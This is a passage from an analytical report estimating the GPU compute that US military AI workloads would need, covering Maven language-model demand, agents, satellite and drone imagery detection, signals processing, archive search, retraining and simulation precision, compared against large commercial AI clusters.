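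GPUs process tokens more slowly when prompts are very long. Wccftech reports 226 tokens a second per GPU for long-context work on Nvidia's GB300 racks. At that rate, peak demand would require about 1,000 GPUs, or far fewer if the figure counts only the tokens the model generates, as is common in such tests.

### Heavier models, rush hours and a larger war

DeepSeek's models may need much less computing power to run than the ones the Pentagon uses. Stanley's court statement names a government version of xAI's Grok as one of the models in Maven, and xAI has not published how many tokens a GPU can produce with it. The table below starts from 50 GPUs, and its assumptions become steadily more pessimistic. The percentages are shares of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

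| Assumption | Factor | On its own | Combined with the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's peak day at DeepSeek's rate | 1 | 50 (0.05%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| Each token takes ten times as much chip time | 10 | 500 (0.5%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| The busiest hour is three times the day's average | 3 | 150 (0.15%) | 1,500 (1.5%) |
| Separate copies for each network, with spares | 2 | 100 (0.1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
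| A war with ten times the demand | 10 | 500 (0.5%) | 30,000 (30%) |
| A war with a hundred times the demand, instead of ten | 100 | 5,000 (5%) | 300,000 (300%) |

The factor of three for the busiest hour is deliberately high. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its daily peak, only 23 per cent more than its average, but military demand could peak more sharply because many users may respond to the same missile attack at once.

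The separate copies are necessary because the Pentagon keeps its unclassified, secret and top-secret networks apart. The Army, for example, planned to deploy its language-model service separately on its secret and higher networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. Idle GPUs on one network can't serve users on another. Each network also needs at least one full copy of the model, so three networks with one rack each would take 216 GPUs even with few users.

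The last two rows are guesses about a war with China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that such a war would require far more computing than the Pentagon plans for, but the video summary of its proposal gives no number of chips.

A ten-fold rise in token use is easy to imagine. The United States struck an average of 342 targets a day in Iran, and Maven's peak daily use works out to about 58 million tokens per target, although many of those tokens had nothing to do with strikes. A campaign with ten times as many targets would use about 200 billion tokens a day if use per target stayed the same.

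A hundred-fold rise would require wider use as well as a larger war. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon wants to extend Maven to more than 3 million users. If each used 400,000 tokens a day, the daily total would be 1.2 trillion, 60 times the peak in the Iran war. In February 2025, DeepSeek was serving about two-thirds of that 1.2 trillion with 1,814 GPUs.

The 300,000 GPUs in the bottom row are about three-quarters of the Abilene campus. That number assumes chips of the H100's generation. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a B300 produces 1.8 to 5.4 times as many tokens as an H200, so the same work might take 55,000 to 165,000 B300s, still most or all of a 100,000-GPU cluster. This worst case depends on several pessimistic assumptions being right at once. With DeepSeek's lighter model, a hundred-fold rise in demand would need only 5,000 GPUs.

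A longer war would not by itself need more chips. Harper reports Stanley as saying the Pentagon is preparing for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. The number of GPUs needed depends on demand in the busiest hours, so a 180-day war with the same daily demand as a 38-day one would need the same hardware, but would keep it from its owner for much longer.

### Why the Pentagon calls compute a bottleneck

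Stanley also said that "compute is a bottleneck" in the speech where he gave the 894 million figure. He was less afraid of the adversary than of failing to keep up with his own users. His remark about compute seems hard to reconcile with a peak demand that a single rack could handle.

Most of the difference comes from which chips the Pentagon can use. Mazol says the department needs "secure compute", and commercial GPUs don't count until officials approve them for classified data. The department can therefore be short of a few hundred accredited GPUs even though the country has millions of others.

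Language models are also only part of what the Pentagon wants to run. Its planned AI Arsenal would have three tiers of data centre, and Stanley told Congress what each is for. National centres of more than 100 megawatts would train very large models on classified data. Regional centres of more than 10 megawatts would adapt models to local equipment and dialects, and portable units of up to 1 megawatt would analyse drone video and signals near the front. A 100-megawatt centre that only served DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model could handle about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. That is more than 200 times Maven's peak, so training is a much better explanation for a centre of that size than chat is.

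Sometimes money limits how much AI a military can use. The Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens in May 2026, and by mid-June the Army had used up its pool and brought limits back, according to an email quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. Hale (2026), in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*, also reports that troops used up their allowance faster than expected. An opinion article in Washington Technology (2026) argues that the Army ran out because it had succeeded in getting people to use AI, not because of a simple budgeting mistake.

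The point about demand is fair, but the Army ran out of tokens it had paid for, and nothing in the email suggests that the supplier ran out of GPUs. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running R1 on B300s at $0.35 per million tokens, so Maven's peak day would cost about $7,000 on that hardware. The leading AI companies charge many times that rate for their best models.

Officials also have a budget request to defend. The Pentagon is asking for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in the 2027 financial year, by the Special Competitive Studies Project's count, and warnings of a chip shortage help justify the request. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that a retired general called a possible wartime shortage "catastrophic". Such warnings may well be right about the next war, but the published figures from the last one don't show that serving language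 models needed many chips.

### How agents could change the numbers

The best reason to expect much higher demand is that agents don't have to wait for people. A staff officer can type only so many questions and read only so many answers in a day. An agent can search files, run a program, check the result and start again all night, and one officer can start many agents. An ordinary chatbot exchange needs only several hundred tokens, while the median request in a SemiAnalysis benchmark based on real coding-agent sessions contains 140,000 tokens of input. These inputs are so large because the agent resends its instructions and history to the model at every step.

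If Stanley's 894 million tokens are comparable with the 20 billion peak, agents accounted for less than 5 per cent of it and had only a small role in the Iran war. They are spreading quickly, though. Pentagon staff built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in about two weeks in April, an official told DefenseScoop (2026). Many are probably simple assistants that answer questions about one set of documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has more ambitious plans with Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China. The office says their Agent Network project will deploy its first targeting agents within a year of launch. Agents for cyber operations could add further demand.

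If 100,000 agents each sent one 140,000-token request a minute, day and night, they would use 20 trillion tokens a day, a thousand times Maven's peak. At DeepSeek's average rate, processing them would take 47,000 GPUs, nearly half of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

But most of each request repeats the one before it. SemiAnalysis estimates that a perfect cache could supply 99.2 per cent of the median request, which leaves about 1,100 new tokens to read. If each reply is 500 tokens, about 900 GPUs could do the reading and writing at DeepSeek's speeds. This figure excludes the extra time that long contexts take.

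Memory then becomes the main problem. At 100 kilobytes per token, one agent's cached context fills 14 gigabytes, so 100,000 agents need 1.4 petabytes. That is the spare memory of about 117 Fairwater racks, or 8,400 GPUs. Operators can keep some of the cache on disk, as DeepSeek does, but they must move it back into memory whenever the agent takes another step. The same thousand-fold rise in tokens could therefore take from about 1 per cent of the cluster to almost half, depending mostly on how well the cache works.

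Demand for chips could also grow more slowly than the number of agents, because many agents would lack the data they need. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI could help resupply ammunition and plan daily air missions. It found large possible gains in both, but much of the necessary information is in slides and spreadsheets that only individual units have. CSET considers access to this data a bigger obstacle than developing the software, and more GPUs would not remove it.

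## Imagery, video and signals

One modern GPU running a standard object detector could search 10 million square kilometres of satellite images a day. A more flexible model that can answer questions about each image would need between 70 and 1,600 GPUs to do the same. Radio signals are harder to process remotely because a single wideband receiver produces more data than that satellite survey. A large cluster is most useful for searching stored material and retraining models when the enemy's equipment changes.

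### From the satellite to the analyst

A satellite sends its pictures to a ground station by radio. Vantor, an American company with ten imaging satellites, can get a picture to the ground as little as 15 minutes after taking it. Computers on the ground then even out differences in brightness between the camera's sensors and use a model of the terrain to move each pixel to its correct place on the map. These corrections require moving a lot of data but little arithmetic, so ordinary processors can make them.

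The corrected image is far too large for an object detector, a computer-vision model that typically takes images several hundred pixels across. Software therefore cuts the image into tiles. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) describes a method that uses tiles 416 pixels wide with a 15 per cent overlap, so a truck on the edge of one tile should appear whole in the next. The detector draws a box around each object, labels it and gives it a score. The software then works out where each box lies in the full image. If two boxes cover the same truck, it keeps the one with the higher score.

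The results go to an analyst's queue. Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target on the screen, and a person accepts or rejects the label. The systems of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the US spy satellites, detect hundreds of classes of object for analysts, according to the NRO's director (Scolese, 2026, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*). The NRO is also moving some recognition onto the satellites themselves, which would leave less work for computers on the ground.

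### Ten million square kilometres a day

Ten million square kilometres is slightly more than the area of China. Vantor says its satellites can photograph an area the size of Australia every day, about 7.7 million square kilometres. If each pixel covers half a metre by half a metre, the calculation for a standard detector goes like this:

- 10 million km² = 10¹³ m², and each square metre has 4 pixels, so there are 4 × 10¹³ pixels.
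- A tile of 800 × 800 pixels has 640,000 pixels, which gives 62.5 million tiles.
- With a 15 per cent overlap, each tile adds only 680 × 680 new pixels, which gives 86.5 million tiles.
- One GPU processes 1,875 tiles a second, or 162 million a day.
- 86.5 million ÷ 162 million = 0.53 GPUs.

The speed is for RetinaNet, a conventional detector, and comes from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, which reports the company's results in an industry-wide speed test. *AI Inference*, a fuller list of such results, shows that the chips were H200s and the images were 800 by 800 pixels.

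In practice the operator would need several GPUs, because pictures arrive in bursts and an agency may want separate detectors for ships, aircraft and vehicles. With five detectors and three times the average number of pictures in the busiest hour, the operator would need eight GPUs, the number in one ordinary server.

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, is much slower than a detector but far more flexible. An analyst can ask it for "sheds with fresh vehicle tracks" without anyone training a detector for them. The software company Red Hat tested Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model with 235 billion weights, and got 79 answers a second from eight B200s and 18 from eight H200s. That is about 850,000 answers a day for each B200 and 195,000 for each H200.

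The number of tiles depends on the size of the objects to be found. Software usually scales every tile to the same input size, so each tile takes the same computing time, as *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) explains, and covering an area with smaller tiles therefore takes more computing. *A Comparison of Deep Learning Object Detection Models for Satellite Imagery* (2020) used pictures covering 2.4 square kilometres to find oil and gas wells, but pictures covering only 0.0324 square kilometres (180 metres by 180 metres) to find small cars. The last row of the table uses the smaller area.

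| Tiles | Number per day | Detector (H200s) | Vision-language model (B200s) | Vision-language model (H200s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m wide, no overlap | 62.5 million | 0.4 | 73 | 321 |
| 400 m wide, 15% overlap | 86.5 million | 0.5 | 101 | 444 |
| 180 m wide, no overlap | 309 million | 1.9 | 362 | 1,586 |

Even the largest number is less than 2 per cent of a 100,000-GPU cluster. The vision-language figures are rougher than the others because the test used photographs of goods for sale. According to MLCommons, the industry group that runs the test, the model gets a product's photo, title and description and has to return its category and brand in a fixed format. Checking whether a tile contains a missile launcher is a similar job, but writing a paragraph about every tile would take longer. The test imitates a system at the shopping company Shopify that already handles 40 million products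 a day, about half the scale of the example.

An agency could also avoid most of the computation by running the detector first. If the detector flagged one tile in fifty, the vision-language model would have 1.7 million tiles to examine, which would require two B200s.

US military and intelligence satellites collect much more than Vantor's do, and the NRO has added over 200 satellites in two years. Running a single detector over ten times the area would take ten times as many chips, which is still only about five H200s.

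### A thousand drones

Drone video frames are smaller, but there are many more of them. A thousand feeds at 30 frames a second produce 30,000 frames a second. If the software shrinks each frame to a single 800-pixel picture, RetinaNet needs 16 H200s. Shrinking a frame can make a distant person disappear, so an operator may prefer to keep the full 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and cut each frame into six tiles. That raises the load to 180,000 tiles a second, which needs 96 H200s. Little changes between frames, so the operator could check five tiled frames a second from each feed instead of 30, which would cut the requirement to 16 H200s.

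Much smaller chips can do this too. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists several compact detectors that take about 2.5 milliseconds per picture on Nvidia's T4, a 70-watt chip from 2018. At that speed, one T4 can handle 13 feeds at full frame rate, and 75 T4s can handle all thousand. A unit near the front could therefore process its own video without using the cluster in Texas.

A vision-language model that processed one whole frame per second from each feed would handle 1,000 images a second. This is almost exactly the rate for the satellite survey with overlapping tiles, so it would also take 101 B200s or 444 H200s. The job would fill a large cluster only if the model processed all six tiles of all 30 frames per second. That would take about 18,000 B200s or 80,000 H200s, mostly to re-examine the same ground.

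Before Maven, a seven-person team working seven days a week could review about 15 per cent of the video from Predator drones, and the rest "just was thrown out", former deputy defence secretary Bob Work recalled in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024).

### What the US geospatial agency handles

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the US armed forces and produces Maven's computer-vision detections. In *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), its deputy director told Congress that the agency's web service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025 and that over 400,000 people have access to it. That is about 890,000 deliveries a day, though the same image may go to many users. Markham (2026) also reports that NGA Maven has over 30,000 active users and produces "millions of detections". MeriTalk (2025) quotes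 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, as putting the number of detections in the millions per day.

Markham also said that automated tools do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work at the agency's regional processing sites. NGA buys some detection as a finished service. Under a 2025 contract, Maxar, now Vantor, counts aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars at places the agency chooses (Maxar 2025). Watching selected places takes far less computing than searching the whole of China every day.

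Even so, Whitworth complained of a shortage of computing power in 2024. He said the numbers of detections and models had both risen sharply while the agency had "the same level of compute that you had in 2017", and processing was slowing down. Maven lets users build their own models, and every extra model that runs over the same pictures adds to the work. Running a hundred detectors on every tile in the example would take 53 H200s, which would be a lot for an agency with 2017 equipment but less than a rack of new chips.

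A year later Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object appearing and Maven detecting it had fallen by 80 per cent. He attributed this partly to better models and partly to buying enough computing power in time. He still expected demand to grow and thought it might exceed supply.

### How accurate the detectors are

Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is thin and mostly old. Its first model went to the Middle East in 2017 and was right about 60 per cent of the time in its first days. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent accuracy after a week of trials. But a book reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts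 of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The objects, terrain and scoring probably differed between these tests, so the results don't show a trend.

The speed figures above are for RetinaNet, which had to score about 0.38 on everyday photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. A military user would probably want a more accurate but slower detector. One that was ten times slower would need about five GPUs for the satellite survey instead of half of one.

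False alarms strain staffing more than computing capacity. If the detector raises one false alarm for every 1,000 tiles, 86.5 million tiles a day produce 86,500 false alarms. If each takes a minute to reject, the agency needs 180 analysts on eight-hour shifts for that task alone. Hurried analysts may not check carefully. One officer in Kraus's review described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

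A detector can also identify a vehicle correctly without showing who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor's account in Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the occupants were three farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. More GPUs would have found the vehicle faster but would not have identified its occupants. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. A member of the Maven team has argued that better AI would have prevented the 2021 Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians, but nobody can test that claim.

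### From radio waves to numbers

Signals analysis starts with a receiver that turns the voltage from an antenna into numbers. To capture 1 gigahertz of spectrum, it has to take a billion samples a second. Each sample has two components, which together record the strength and phase of the wave. At 16 bits per component, the data rate is:

1 billion samples × 2 components × 16 bits = 32 gigabits per second

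One receiver produces 346 terabytes a day. The satellite survey of 10 million square kilometres produces about 55 terabytes before compression if the camera takes black-and-white pictures at 11 bits per pixel, as Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists for the WorldView-1 satellite.

The next step is usually a Fourier transform, which splits the recording into narrow frequency channels. GPUs do this quickly, but it uses little of an AI chip's computing capacity. A transform over 4,096 samples takes about 60 operations and 16 bytes of memory traffic per sample, or roughly 4 operations per byte. An H100's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, can do about 300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so they would be idle nearly all the time. Because memory bandwidth limits the speed, *Efficient channelization on a Graphics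 Processing Unit* (Merry, 2023) measures software for South Africa's MeerKAT telescope against what the GPU's memory can deliver.

The work is still manageable. More than a decade ago, the system in *A GPU-Based Wide-Band Radio Spectrometer* (Chennamangalam, Scott and colleagues, 2014) used one GPU to split 1.1 gigahertz of spectrum into channels in real time, in both polarizations of the radio wave. That is slightly more than the combined output of two receivers in this example.

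### Beams and bearings

Beamforming lets an array of antennas receive signals from one direction by delaying each antenna's signal by the right amount and adding the signals together. To form many beams at once, a computer multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of samples, which is the operation matrix units are designed for. Each sample contributes to every beam, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads.

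*The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (Oostrum, Veenboer and colleagues, 2025) reports over 600 trillion operations a second at 16 bits on AMD's MI300X. Beamforming with 256 antennas, 256 beams and 1 gigahertz of spectrum takes about 524 trillion operations a second, so a single chip could just about do the arithmetic. But the antennas would produce 8.2 terabits of data a second, and each GPU's link to Fairwater's scale-out network carries only 0.8 terabits a second, so receiving the data would take at least eleven GPUs.

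*GPU-Powered Coherent Beamforming* (Magro, Zarb Adami and Hickish, 2014) suggested that few astronomers had tried GPUs for beamforming because they assumed the connection into the chip would be too slow. The paper's beamformer reached 1.3 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's K20, about ten times as fast as an ordinary processor. The newer result is more than 450 times faster, partly because it uses less precise numbers, but the connection into the chip has become only about eight times faster.

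A computer can locate a transmitter by correlating the signals from pairs of antennas, which means comparing them to find which antenna received the wave first. *Correlating Radio Astronomy Signals with Many-Core Hardware* (2017) points out that a correlator does little arithmetic relative to the amount of data it loads. This ratio of arithmetic to data rises in larger arrays because each antenna's signal is used in more pairs.

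Military signals processing is mostly secret, but radio telescopes do much the same processing and their designs are published. *The 256-antenna Coherent All-Sky Monitor* (2026) describes a new array that produces 387 gigabits of data a second. Two servers with a total of 20 workstation GPUs receive the data, form beams, correlate the antenna signals, make images and search for short bursts. At the same rate per GPU, processing the data from 1,000 receivers that each produce 32 gigabits a second would take about 1,650 GPUs. That is a fairly small part of a training cluster, whose chips are also much more powerful than workstation GPUs.

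### Why the raw signal stays near the antenna

Most of the spectrum is empty or uninteresting at any moment, so an operator can discard nearly all of the 32 gigabits a second once a computer near the antenna has found the useful parts. The table shows how far the data could shrink for one receiver that picks up 400 voice channels and 20 radars. The channel width, the number of radar pulses and the size of each record are illustrative.

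| What leaves the site | How it adds up | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| The raw signal | 1 GHz at 32 bits per sample | 32 Gbit/s |
| Active voice channels only | 400 channels of 25 kHz | 320 Mbit/s |
| Descriptions of radar pulses | 20 radars, 1,000 pulses a second each, 32 bytes per pulse | 5 Mbit/s |
| Transcripts of the voice channels | 400 people talking at 150 words a minute | about 50 kbit/s |

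Telescopes also do their first processing close to the antennas, often on other kinds of chip. The Square Kilometre Array's low-frequency telescope in Australia sends 6 terabits a second to 400 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a specific task. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) puts their total power at 60 kilowatts, less than half the draw of one Fairwater rack. *The DSA/Chronoscope fast radio burst survey* (2026) describes the design for the DSA, a planned observatory in Nevada, where FPGAs split the signal into channels before data-centre GPUs process it.

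The Australian telescope sends up to 5.76 terabits of data a second onward to a computing centre in Perth, hundreds of kilometres away, so a remote cluster could in principle take in something close to raw signals. But the telescope is stationary, operates in peacetime and has a dedicated fibre line. A ship or surveillance aircraft can't count on those conditions.

Identifying a radar takes little computing once its pulses have been measured. Software compares their frequency, length and timing with a library of known emitters, and a small neural network can sometimes recognise an individual transmitter by flaws in its signal. Both tasks can run on a chip aboard an aircraft as well as in a data centre.

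Speech suits a cluster because compressed voice is easy to send. Red Hat ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on eight H200 GPUs and measured 36,396 tokens a second, or about 4,550 per GPU. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, so one H200 could transcribe more than 1,300 conversations in real time. The test recordings were English audiobooks, however. A shouted conversation in dialect over a bad radio would take somewhat more computing and produce many more mistakes. Translating the transcript with a language model adds a few hundred tokens for each minute of speech.

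### Searching the archive

Live processing only has to keep up with the sensors, so if 16 GPUs can handle a thousand drone feeds, 10,000 more GPUs would hardly improve the result. Extra GPUs do shorten the search of an archive, because each one can process a different part of it.

If analysts learn in the third week of a war that the enemy hides missile launchers in a certain kind of farm building, they may want to search the past year's imagery for every such building and every vehicle that visited one. A year of imagery covering 10 million square kilometres a day contains 31.6 billion tiles. A million hours of intercepted speech would contain about 12 billion tokens.

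| Job | GPU-days | Time on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector over a year of imagery (H200s) | 195 | 28 minutes |
| Vision-language model over a year of imagery (B200s) | 37,000 | 3.7 days |
| Vision-language model over a year of imagery (H200s) | 162,000 | 16 days |
| Transcribing a million hours of speech (H200s) | 31 | 4 minutes |

An agency with 100 B200s of its own would need a year to do the second job. An Abilene-sized building, with about 50,000 GPUs, could do it in less than a day. This job is the best case for borrowing a very large cluster among the imagery and signals work here.

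The shortest times in the table are too low, because storage can't deliver data that fast. A year of imagery takes up about 20 petabytes, and reading it in 28 minutes would require loading 12 terabytes every second. The archive also has to be on site before the search starts, and copying it there could take longer than the search.

Analysts can avoid reprocessing the imagery for every search. A model can convert each tile into a list of, say, 1,024 numbers that describe its contents, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. At two bytes per number, the lists for the whole year would take up 65 terabytes, which fits in the memory of five Fairwater racks. A new search then only has to compare one list with all the others. Memory bandwidth limits the speed, as with Fourier transforms, but the GPUs could still read through all the lists in well under a second.

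NGA doesn't publish the size of its classified holdings. Whitworth said only that NGA moves and stores more data in the intelligence agencies' shared cloud than any other agency. One of its unclassified collections, which developers use to build recognition models, contains 1.4 million images totaling nearly 200 terabytes, according to NGA (2025). If each pixel takes two bytes, one rack of 72 B200s could run the vision-language model on the whole collection in about three and a half days.

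Raw radio recordings are less promising. A hundred receivers would produce 35 petabytes a day, so an agency can keep only selected parts. The 256-antenna telescope holds raw data from its distant stations in a temporary buffer and saves it only if the main array detects something. Analysts therefore cannot go back to a signal that nobody recognised as interesting when it arrived.

### Teaching the models new equipment

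Recognition models go out of date during a war. The enemy brings in a new vehicle, welds a cage over an old one or paints decoys, and a detector that wasn't trained on them may miss them. The operator has to collect pictures of the new equipment, have people label them, train the model further, test it and send the new version to its users.

The training step uses the kind of hardware AI companies own, but not much of it. In Nvidia's fastest result, RetinaNet trained in 1.4 minutes. Even if that took 10,000 GPUs, it was about 230 GPU-hours, which a single eight-GPU server could finish in 29 hours. Adapting a language model with 70 billion weights to a new kind of document took 0.4 minutes in the same tests. With a cluster, engineers could train hundreds of versions at once, for different sensors, seasons and types of camouflage, and keep the best.

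They could also use the cluster to make training pictures when real ones are scarce. Nvidia reports that one GPU can produce about four pictures a second with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, so a million would take about three GPU-days. If the generator has never encountered a particular tank, though, its pictures of that tank may teach the detector the wrong details, so generated pictures can't fully replace photographs.

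Retraining large vision-language models takes more computing power. The regional centres that Stanley described to Congress would do this kind of retraining. Each would have 10 megawatts, about a tenth of the power of an Abilene building and enough to run about 70 Fairwater racks, or 5,000 GPUs. That gives some indication of how much computing power the department thinks retraining for one region requires.

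Labelling is harder to speed up. Whitworth said in 2024 that his analysts would object to spending 15 per cent of their day on it. Some Maven users build models in the field from drone footage and hand-held sensors, which puts the work closer to people who have encountered the new equipment. A vision-language model could suggest labels, but someone who can identify the new vehicle would still have to check them.

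Approval can take even longer. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that NGA has invited companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. If each retrained model had to complete the full process, one whose training began on the first day of the Iran campaign would have been approved more than seven weeks after the campaign ended.

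## Simulation

A cluster of 100,000 GB200s, the chip Crusoe announced for Abilene, could in theory do more than twice as much 64-bit arithmetic as El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the United States. The same number of B300s, which are newer and about as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, could do only about 7 per cent as much as El Capitan. So for physics simulations that rely on 64-bit arithmetic, the generation of chip matters more than the size of the cluster. Campaign models and wargames need little 64-bit arithmetic, so almost any cluster could run them.

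### What armed forces simulate

Physical simulations calculate the behaviour of physical systems, such as a blast wave in a street, the air around a missile, next week's weather or the inside of an ageing nuclear warhead. The software usually divides space into a grid of cells. At each short step of simulated time, it calculates the new pressure, temperature and speed in every cell from the previous values in that cell and its neighbours. This requires FP64 or FP32 arithmetic and fast memory. A grid spread across many racks also requires a fast network.

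Campaign models move ships, aircraft and brigades around a map and use random numbers to decide who detects and hits whom. Analysts run them thousands of times because a lucky shot may decide the outcome of a single run. These programs are full of rules and exceptions, which suit ordinary processors better than GPUs, but AI clusters have many ordinary processors too. NVIDIA lists 2,592 processor cores in a GB200 rack, so Abilene's roughly 5,600 racks would have over 14 million. China's LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, has 13.8 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If one run of a campaign model takes an hour on one core, a single rack could finish 10,000 runs in about four hours.

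Developers also build simulated worlds to train the software that flies a drone or drives a vehicle. Over millions of attempts, the software controls a simulated vehicle, receives a score and adjusts itself. FP32 is usually precise enough to simulate the vehicle's motion, and the neural network that controls it needs 16 bits or fewer. Each world can run separately, so the work spreads across a cluster as easily as serving does. Realistic camera images are harder to produce because the H100 lacks the ray-tracing units that graphics cards use to draw them.

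The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a simulation project, Ender's Foundry, among its seven "pace-setting projects." The project is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and the feedback between developing simulations and using them, to stay ahead of enemies that have AI (Department of War, 2026). That description fits campaign models and simulated worlds better than nuclear physics, so most of the project could probably run on chips with little FP64 hardware.

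### Why long calculations use FP64

An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. FP32 has about seven decimal digits, and the 8-bit formats used in AI have fewer than two. In a long physics simulation, each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so small errors can build up.

Suppose the air pressure in a cell is 100,000 pascals and should rise by 0.003 pascals at each step. Near 100,000, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.008 pascals apart, so the computer rounds the new value back to 100,000 every time. After a million steps the pressure should have risen by 3,000 pascals, but the simulated pressure is still 100,000. Neighbouring FP64 numbers are about 15 trillionths of a pascal apart, so FP64 can record the increase at each step.

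Programmers can avoid some of these losses, for example by storing only the difference from normal pressure. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its daily forecasts in FP32, according to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. Lower precision is risky, though. When NVIDIA's engineers tried TF32, a shorter format, on part of the same forecasting system, the errors in wind speed were too large to fit on their chart.

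### What the newest chips gave up

The table shows the speed of one chip in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), from NVIDIA's specifications. NVIDIA often lists speeds that assume half the numbers in a matrix are zero. That is rarely true in physical simulations, so the table uses speeds that don't assume this.

| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 (67 for matrices) | 67 | 1,979 | not supported |
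| B200 and GB200 | 37–40 | 75–80 | 4,500–5,000 | 9,000–10,000 |
| B300 and GB300 | 1.25–1.4 | 75–83 | 4,500–5,000 | 13,500–15,000 |
| Rubin | 33 | 130 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Between the B200 and the B300, Nvidia cut FP64 speed by a factor of about 30 and raised 4-bit speed by half. Rubin, the newest generation, restores most of the FP64 speed. A weather centre that works in FP32 would lose nothing by using B300s.

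The loss is smaller for programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of updating each cell in a grid from its six neighbours, which takes about one operation for every two bytes read. A B300's memory could supply data fast enough for 4 teraflops of this work, but its FP64 units can do only 1.3. A B200 would reach 4. The older H100 would reach about 1.7, more than the B300, despite having less than half the memory bandwidth of either newer chip.

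Many useful physical simulations would fit in a single rack. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory. That is enough to simulate a cube of city 550 metres across in 10-centimetre cells, if each cell needs 80 bytes to store old and new values of five quantities. A blast wave moving at 1,000 metres a second crosses a cell in a tenth of a millisecond, so simulating two seconds of explosion takes 20,000 steps. If the GPUs go through their memory four times per step, the run takes about half an hour, or roughly three times as long on B300s. Real programs would be slower, but each of a cluster's 1,390 racks could simulate a different bomb or street at the same time.

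### A training cluster against El Capitan

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations in FP64. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and uses simulation to maintain them. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops (1.809 million teraflops) in the November 2026 list. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops without any accelerators.

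| Machine | FP64 exaflops |
|---|---|
| El Capitan, measured | 1.8 |
| All 500 listed systems together, measured | 19.6 |
| Abilene with 400,000 GB200s, peak | 16 |
| Abilene if the chips were GB300s, peak | 0.56 |
| Colossus 1 with its reported mix of chips, peak | 14 |
| A 100-megawatt cluster of 40,000 Rubins, peak | 1.3 |

Even at half its peak, Abilene with GB200s would be more than four times as fast as El Capitan. With GB300s, it would be less than a third as fast as El Capitan. Both versions would have the same rating in H100-equivalents because each would do about 2,000 exaflops at 8 bits. Comparing that 8-bit figure with El Capitan's Linpack score would misleadingly make Abilene seem 1,100 times as fast.

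Linpack overstates the performance of most machines. Xinhua reports that LineShine reached 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops) on HPCG, a second test in which the chips spend much more of their time waiting for data. That was the best HPCG result in the world, but only 1 per cent of LineShine's Linpack speed.

A training cluster's network should be good enough for many large simulations. Suppose each GPU holds a cube of a billion cells with five FP64 values per cell. At each step it sends the outer layer of cells, about 240 megabytes, to neighbouring GPUs. This takes 2.4 milliseconds on a Fairwater link. Reading and writing all the values in memory takes at least 10 milliseconds, so the GPU can exchange the data during that time. Programs that combine values from the whole grid at every step are harder, because they send many small messages and have to wait for each one.

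NVIDIA (2026) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has chosen Rubin chips for Mission, its next machine for national security work. Scientists there evidently think Rubin's FP64 speed is adequate for their purposes. AI developers are buying the same chip in much larger numbers. Only 27 new systems entered the November TOP500 list, the fewest since the list began in 1993. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

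### Making FP64 out of smaller numbers

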